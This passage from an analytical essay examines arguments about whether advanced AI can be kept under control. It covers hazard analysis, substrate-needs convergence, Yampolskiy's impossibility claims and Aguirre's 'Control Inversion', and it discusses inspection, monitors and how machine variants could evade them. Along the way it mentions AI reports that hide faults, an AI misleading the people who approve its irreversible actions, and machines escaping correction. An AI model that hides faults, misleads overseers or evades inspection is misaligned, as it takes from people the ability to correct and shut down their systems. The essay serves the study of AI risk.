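3. For each command, ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it unnecessarily, gave it at the wrong time or kept it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Trace why each of these errors might occur.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chats for bomb threats. Officials might not give the command to switch such an agent off because they depend on it, or because its reports hide the fault. They might give the command too late because the agent works faster than they do, or switch the agent back on before anyone has found the cause. The system could fail even if every component worked as its designers intended.

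The method can reveal a missing instrument or a command that nobody has the authority to give, and it needs no growth factors or probabilities. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every route to failure. A map also can't show whether a loop's strength is 0.6 or 1.2, so we can't use it to tell whether a small problem will fade or grow.

Controls can also decay while nothing goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe how organisations relax their rules after a period without accidents, even if they avoided accidents only by luck, until an event exposes several weaknesses at once. They recommend regular audits and a review of the controls whenever the system changes.

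Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that once AI systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, a malfunction could trigger one even if the systems' goals were sound. They consider it highly unlikely that such a society would avoid a serious threat forever, but they don't estimate the risk, so we can conclude little from their argument about the next century. Their advice to give each system only the permissions it needs would be useful whatever the risk, because it reduces the chance of a trigger and the damage one could do.

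Both analyses leave out much of what gradual disempowerment involves. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their classification because it is so uncertain, and Barrett and colleagues analyse one human controller overseeing one system, not cases where no single controller exists. Even if an analyst mapped every company, ministry and court separately and found that each could switch off its own AI, the maps would not show whether any of them could do so without serious harm to itself while the others kept theirs running.

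## The argument that self-sustaining AI cannot be kept safe

In accounts of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because machines do more of the work. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen ask what would happen if machines did all of it, including making their own replacement parts. They argue that machines made of silicon and metal would gradually change the Earth to suit those materials, whatever goals their designers gave them. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where a system's substrate is its physical material. Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, developed the argument, and Ellen, whom he mentors, has written the more accessible versions.

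Ellen's essay *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives a short version, which rests on five premises:

1. Some future machinery learns, maintains itself and produces its own parts without people. Because parts wear out, it also has to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply them.
2. Its components vary, since it keeps learning new code and making new hardware.
3. Components become more common if their effects on their surroundings happen to help them last or multiply.
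4. The surroundings that help these components differ from those that humans need.
5. No control system built into the machinery can correct enough of these effects to stop the process.

The first premise covers more than a single robot or program. Ellen would count a whole company or economy as general AI if it no longer needed people to operate and maintain it.

The third premise doesn't require anyone to intend the result. Suppose two chip factory designs work equally well, except that one gives off a gas that protects its equipment from corrosion. Factories of that design break down less often, so over time the machinery builds more of them, and the gas accumulates in the air. This differs from instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that an AI with almost any goal will plan to acquire things useful for most goals, such as more computers.

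The mechanism has a precedent in microbes that gave off oxygen as waste and changed the whole atmosphere over hundreds of millions of years. A critic of Ellen on the forum LessWrong, who finds the ecological argument valuable but not conclusive, notes that this change is believed to have wiped out most of the life that couldn't live with oxygen. Some of that life survived the change and still exists in mud and in animals' guts.

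The fourth premise needs more support than it gets. Ellen points out that making chips takes temperatures above 1400 °C, that computers run best when very cold, and that either extreme would kill a person. But people already work near the furnaces that melt silicon for wafers, since only the inside of the furnace has to be hot. Similarly, a machine that is damaged by oxygen could fill its building with nitrogen, which would be far easier than removing about a million billion tonnes of oxygen from the atmosphere.

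Ellen also argues that hardware tolerates a much wider range of conditions than human bodies do. This gives a better version of the premise, that machines would have no reason to avoid making the planet lethal to humans as a side effect, even if they don't need it to be. Whether they would make it lethal depends on what their waste contains and how much of it there is, and physical needs alone don't determine either.

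### Two conclusions

Ellen draws two distinct conclusions. The first, which he calls uncontainability, is that nobody can give a valid statistical guarantee that the chance of AGI killing all humans in the long term stays below some acceptable percentage. The second is that this chance necessarily approaches 100% given enough time.

The second conclusion implies the first, but not the other way round, because a chance that nobody can bound may still be small. Ellen considers uncontainability enough reason never to come close to building AGI. Someone could agree out of caution and still reject the claim that extinction is certain.

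The two conclusions also require different evidence. The first requires showing that every method of estimating the risk fails. The second requires showing that some force pushes towards extinction and that nothing can balance it. Selection is supposed to be that force, and the weakness of control is supposed to explain why nothing can balance it.

### Five steps of control

According to Ellen, any system that controls AGI has to repeat five steps, and each has its own limits:

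| Step | What the control system does | Limit that Ellen raises |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Takes in signals from the environment and from its own hardware | Sensors miss effects that are very small or widely scattered, and some of these may grow |
| Model | Builds a picture of the environment from the signals | Society and nature may be too complex to represent, and the model can't include code that the AI has yet to learn |
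| Simulate | Works out how effects will spread | There may be no faster way to find out what code does than to run it |
| Compare | Measures the effects against reference values for human safety | Different kinds of harm lack a common scale, and somebody has to choose the values |
| Correct | Acts on the environment to change the effects | Corrections take time and reach only some places |

Ellen poses most of these limits as questions for researchers, and says that dozens of published impossibility results seem to apply to one step or another. Earlier sections showed that several of them, including delay, Ashby's law and undecidability, can each prevent safe control only under particular conditions.

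Chaos, which Ellen raises under sensing, makes a system unpredictable but not necessarily unsafe. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. Under the rule x → 4x(1 − x), two starting values that differ by a millionth usually lead to unrelated values after about 20 steps. But any value that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. If harm begins at 2, the system is safe even though nobody can predict its value.

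In discussing comparison, Ellen cites the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. No known method finds the best set quickly in every case, but a simple rule always finds one worth at least half as much. Similarly, a controller that has to avoid extinction may not need the best set of corrections.

Ellen also argues that monitoring can never keep up with the side effects of code. Tracking the side effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces, which have side effects of their own that need still more code to track. This argument would be decisive if a controller had to track every effect. But a smoke alarm tracks almost nothing about a house and still detects most fires, however they start, because they all produce smoke.

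Ellen recognises that all control is incomplete, and therefore proposes testing whether the degree of control possible is greater than the degree needed. This is a better question than whether anyone can control AI completely. In the small example, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), both amounts can be calculated. The controller can supply a correction of at most 1 per step. This is enough to stop a departure of 3 from growing, which takes 0.6 per step, but not a departure of 6, which takes 1.2.

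For AGI, no one has measured how much control is possible or how much is needed, or even defined a unit for either. Ellen argues that control signals would be a tiny subset of all the physical signals in the environment, but this addresses only how much control is possible, not how much correction human survival requires. A helmsman's movements are also a tiny part of what happens in the sea around a ship, yet they are usually enough to keep it off the rocks.

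### Selection against correction

In a simple model, the time a harmful variant takes to spread depends on its advantage per generation and the length of a generation, so both would have to be measured. If one component in a million is a harmful variant, and the ratio of harmful to harmless components grows by 1% with each generation of parts, the variant makes up half of all components after about 1,390 generations. Ellen expects machines to reproduce hardware within days to months. At one generation a month, the variant would take about 116 years to reach half. With an advantage of only 0.1%, it would take about 1,150 years at the same pace.

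Now suppose that inspectors, human or automatic, remove 2% of the harmful components in every generation. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, so the variant becomes rarer even though selection still favors it. If new copies of it keep arising at a rate of one per million components per generation, its share levels off at about 1 in 10,000. In this model, whether the variant spreads depends on its advantage (1% here) and the removal rate (2%), and nobody has estimated either for self-sustaining AI.

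Ellen's strong reply is that inspection selects for whatever it misses. Suppose one in every thousand harmful components belongs to a type that the inspectors can't recognise. This type starts at one in a billion components and still gains 1% per generation, so it reaches half of all components after about 2,080 generations. Recognising 99.9% of the harmful components would therefore delay the takeover by only about 700 generations.

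But inspectors can also look for the harm itself. A variant can make the planet uninhabitable only by changing something people depend on, such as the temperature, the air or the food supply. Ellen answers that temperature and pressure are easy to monitor but that countless subtler conditions matter too. She may be right, but a poison that nobody had identified would still make people ill, and the illness would be a warning. The warning would help only if someone could find the cause and remove it in time.

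Ellen also expects selection to act on the inspectors, because a system that restrains machines for the sake of humans uses resources and slows reproduction, so machines without it will spread. He writes that, in evolutionary terms, the humans who constrain AGI for their own benefit are the parasites. The human immune system has lasted because it helps the body that carries it, and a safety system that helps only humans wouldn't have this advantage.

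Designers could try to make the machinery depend on the same checks that protect people. If a single test checked both that a program can run a factory and that it won't poison the water supply, machines that dropped the test would also lose their protection against broken factories. Selection would still favour machines that kept only the part of the test that protects the factories, so designers would have to make the two parts hard to separate. Nobody knows how well that would work over many generations.

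The argument is much weaker if people still help to reproduce the machinery. Ellen accepts that humans can select aeroplanes to suit human needs, because humans produce them. If self-sustaining machinery could make everything except one essential part, and only people could make that part, people could refuse to supply it for any design that harmed them. This safeguard would fail if the machinery learned to make the part or do without it, but until then the first premise would be false.

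### Can error correction remove variation?

Natural selection needs variation, so several critics have proposed removing the variation. In the comments on *The convergent dynamic we missed*, one critic suggests that an AI could protect its software with checksums and have many copies of itself inspect each other and switch off any copy that has changed. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and a different number usually means that the file has changed.

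The critic has a very strong case that copying errors would not change the software over any period that matters. A 256-bit checksum misses about 1 in 10^77 random errors. Even if machines made a trillion copies per second for ten billion years and every copy contained an error, the chance of missing even one would be below 1 in 10^47.

Ellen replies that such codes catch errors in bits but not in what the bits mean. Engineers can detect a flipped bit because they know what it should have been. But a malicious program may pass the checksum with every bit intact, and so may something harmful that the AI has learned by itself. Machines could then copy the mistake perfectly a billion times. Ellen adds that each new layer, from stored bits up through network messages and applications to neural networks, brings new kinds of error that are harder to define.

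Landry gave a similar answer to a physicist who believed that very good error-correcting codes would solve the problem. Both answers are right, because these codes remove variation caused by faulty copying but not by learning, and Ellen's definition of AGI requires learning. This part of the argument would not apply to an AI that stopped learning new code, but it would adapt less well to a changing world. Its hardware would still vary, although factories can reject parts that don't meet a fixed specification.

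A system could also keep learning but hold a few rules fixed, such as a ban on releasing certain chemicals, and use checksums to protect them from changes. The learning parts might still find ways to cause harm that the rules didn't cover. Ellen expects this to happen eventually. A critic could expect the rules to cover enough of the possible harms, and the dispute can't be settled without knowing what those harms are.

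### Whether restraint could last

The LessWrong critic objects that Landry and Ellen treat a tendency as a necessity. People keep customs that put them at a disadvantage, often for centuries. For example, many Hindus in India don't eat beef even though it would be good food. Children also learn restraint from their parents. On this view, designers might give an AI a restraint so robust that it would not be expected to fail even on geological timescales.

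Ellen answers that children depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, whereas self-sustaining AI would depend on nobody. He adds that restraint would have to extend to almost all of the machinery. Even if most of it moved to other planets, a small part left on Earth could grow until it destroyed the conditions people need. People who eat meat stop growing at adult size, but a population of machines could keep growing.

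The demand for near-universal restraint assumes that restrained machines would not intervene against the others. But they could stop machines that broke the rules if they noticed early and were strong enough, just as a town can remain safe with a few thieves because everyone else locks their doors and supports the police. Ellen would expect such policing to fail in the long run for the same reasons as inspection.

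Another critic, commenting on *The convergent dynamic we missed*, thinks an aligned superintelligence would see the danger and could respond by moving its factories to other planets, rebuilding itself from biological material or, as a last resort, warning people and shutting itself down. Only one of these methods would have to work. Ellen answers that this assumes the AI is already aligned and can stay that way, which he disputes. He also says that an AI made of biological material would no longer be artificial, which keeps his claim true by narrowing it to fewer machines.

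Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that even an AI with no concern for people might restrain itself. He considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips and must decide whether to switch on a second AI that would accumulate power. The second AI would use everything it had to gain more power and return nothing to the first, leaving the first with fewer paperclips. In his model, an AI that understands this will never switch the second one on. The model covers deliberate decisions, but Ellen's process doesn't require any. An AI might refuse to build a rival and still fail to notice thousands of its own parts changing.

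### Whether enough time makes extinction certain

Ellen compares safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine, an idea he takes from Yampolskiy, who has called safe AGI a "perpetual safety device". A perpetual motion machine has to run forever without a source of energy, but it loses some energy to its surroundings in every cycle, so it eventually stops. Ellen argues that a learning machine loses its intended behaviour in a similar way. It keeps changing, and if only a tiny fraction of the possible paths are safe, he argues, it will eventually leave them.

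The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, but they allow a machine with an outside source of energy to keep making corrections indefinitely. A refrigerator keeps food cold for as long as somebody repairs it and supplies electricity. Self-sustaining AI would have a power supply too, so no law of physics prevents it from using some of that power to correct its own changes. Ellen thinks correction would fail because evolution is too complex to control, and the comparison with perpetual motion illustrates this belief without adding evidence for it.

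The fraction of safe paths is not informative either. Nearly all the possible ways to move a steering wheel during a 100-kilometre drive would take the car off the road, but most drivers arrive safely because they don't choose the movements at random.

Failure becomes certain over time only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too fast, as the earlier calculations of accumulated risk showed. If AI kept producing new variants at a steady rate and each had the same chance of escaping control, the risk would stay constant and failure would eventually be certain. If inspection improved faster than new variants appeared, the risk might fall fast enough for people to survive. Ellen's argument would need to rule this out.

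Landry estimates that selection among machine components would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. Ellen gives four reasons why it would be so much faster than biological evolution:

1. The first machines could reuse functions that already exist.
2. Standard hardware lets code spread quickly.
3. Machines reproduce faster than people.
4. The Earth's present condition is further from what machines need than from what living things need, so they would change it more.

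These are reasons to expect evolution to speed up, but they don't contain a rate from which anyone could calculate 500 years.

The estimate can be turned into something measurable. If extinction came from a sudden accident that was equally likely every year, a 99% chance of it within 500 years would mean a yearly risk of about 0.9%. If it came from gradual warming of, say, 20 °C over those 500 years, temperatures would rise by 0.4 °C per decade. Scientists would notice that within a few decades, so people would have centuries of warning. Whether they could act on it would depend on how much power they still had over the machines.

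### What a proof would have to say

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that an impossibility proof about AI would have to show one of two things. The first is that an AI can't copy itself to new hardware or modify itself with both "knowable stability" in how it makes decisions and a low total chance of failure over many rounds. The second is that nobody can reliably bind the AI's decisions to the results its programmers intended as its picture of the world changes.

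This is demanding because the chance of a fatal mistake accumulates over repeated modifications. An AI that modified itself a million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each time, would have a 63% chance of making at least one. To keep the total below 1%, the average chance per modification would have to be about one in a hundred million. Such a proof would support Ellen's conclusion that nobody can bound the risk, but it would not show that extinction is certain. It would also have to account for an AI that accepted only changes it could prove safe, which undecidability does not rule out.

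Neither Landry nor Ellen has published a proof that other researchers could check in the usual way. They sought help writing one through AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and acknowledged in their project description that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from sound premises. They wrote that Landry had formalised his reasoning in a mix of computer programs and precise analytical language, which other researchers could not readily follow.

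The futurist Anders Sandberg, who worked with them, proposed a simplified model. It represents the AI and the system that keeps it aligned as functions that turn strings of zeros and ones into other strings. Each function has a level of complexity and a level of "hashiness", which measures how thoroughly it mixes its inputs. In a very hashy function, changing one digit of the input changes the output unpredictably. The aim was to find out when a control system could still keep the outputs in a desired range.

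Hashiness would make prediction harder, but its effect on control is less obvious, because a controller that can block an output after seeing it doesn't have to predict it. A theorem about hashy functions would therefore apply to AI only if its assumptions matched what real overseers can see and do.

The project aimed to draft at least one paper on uncontainability by the following April and to extend it to extinction afterwards. In June 2025, Ellen, Landry, Sandberg and others planned to meet at the Limits to Control workshop at the University of Louisville. Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" In July 2025, Ellen still listed impossibility theorems among the things the field aimed to discover and verify. No proof of either conclusion appears to have been published since.

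Ellen sometimes answers objections by asking critics to follow the steps of the argument instead of offering counterexamples. This would be fair if the steps formed a proof, although a valid counterexample would still show that one of them was wrong. But the steps depend on rates of variation, selection and correction that nobody has measured, so a critic can suggest different rates without misunderstanding the argument.

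### Yampolskiy's collection of limits

Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He collects arguments and evidence from many fields to show that people can't fully control advanced AI, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks full control is possible. He says computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but in 2021 he wrote that nobody had published a rigorous argument that the AI control problem is solvable even in principle.

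The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled is a good reason to study the limits of control before building something that could kill everyone, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning that an impossibility claim is enormously strong, because it covers every approach anyone will ever think of.

His strongest general argument is that an AI's obedience trades off against its judgement. An AI that follows orders literally will do harm when the orders are bad, while one that decides everything itself leaves people without control. He argues that arrangements in between give up some of each and guarantee neither. A reader replying to *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a post that makes this case, agrees that controlling superintelligence raises severe problems but objects that ruling out two extremes does not rule out everything between them. For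 example, an AI could make ordinary decisions itself but need several people's permission for anything irreversible. This could fail too, perhaps because the AI misleads the people or they stop paying attention, but a proof that control is impossible would have to show that it must fail.

Adding up separate limits raises a similar difficulty. Haider bases the case against containment on five of them: incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility. Each rules out some form of perfect knowledge or control. Together they prove that disaster is unavoidable only if they all block the same step needed to prevent it. A driver can't see round corners, predict other drivers or be sure that the brakes will work, but can still get home by driving slowly.

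The reply is weaker if the AI is looking for gaps. Other cars don't gather at a driver's blind corners, but a hostile superintelligence might exploit the very cases its overseers couldn't check. Many small limits could then matter more together than any one of them does alone. But this is a claim about the AI's aims and abilities, which the theorems in Yampolskiy's survey don't establish.

### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

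In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that superintelligence would absorb power from people instead of giving it to them. Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

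He gives three reasons why they would lose these abilities. Control sets people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Even an AI with perfectly aligned goals would think too fast and too deeply for people to have much control over it. Competition also pushes companies to delegate more and take less care.

To illustrate the second, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400, or ten working weeks. As Jack Clark explains in *Import AI 435*, the employees mean well but can't wait for her, so they work around her until the company runs itself. Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, finds this persuasive and thinks such arguments are getting harder to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others predicted have since appeared in real AI systems.

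A company's board is a partial counterexample. At one-fiftieth speed, the executive would experience about a week for every year that passes at the company. Some boards meet for no more than a week a year, yet they can dismiss the management or refuse a merger. They can do this with so little time because they decide only a few important matters. But they also rely on auditors and courts that work at the same speed as the managers, and the managers can go to prison for lying to them. People overseeing a superintelligence would need something equivalent, most likely other AI systems, and would have to be able to trust those systems.

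The argument about perfectly aligned AI also concerns control more than harm. Small children don't control their parents, and most are better off than if they did. Aguirre distinguishes alignment from control and says that people often confuse them. Ellen's unsafe set contains only conditions in which humans can't survive, and losing all five of Aguirre's abilities would not by itself create those conditions, though a person might still reasonably object to living under a benevolent AI that nobody could overrule.

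Aguirre allows that developers might keep superintelligence under control by formally verifying it, taking extreme care and expanding its abilities gradually, although this would mean reversing almost all current priorities and practices. His conclusion therefore applies to the present course of development. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he describes full AGI as combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy, while the systems of the time lacked at least one of them. His argument would not cover systems that developers deliberately built without one of these properties.

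In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, rather than the AI escaping control. He adds that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk for that reason. Aguirre's and Nielsen's accounts could both be right at different times, if AI first gave its owners great power and later took it from them. An off switch that always worked would solve Aguirre's problem but do much less about Nielsen's, because the person controlling the switch might be using the AI to build a weapon.
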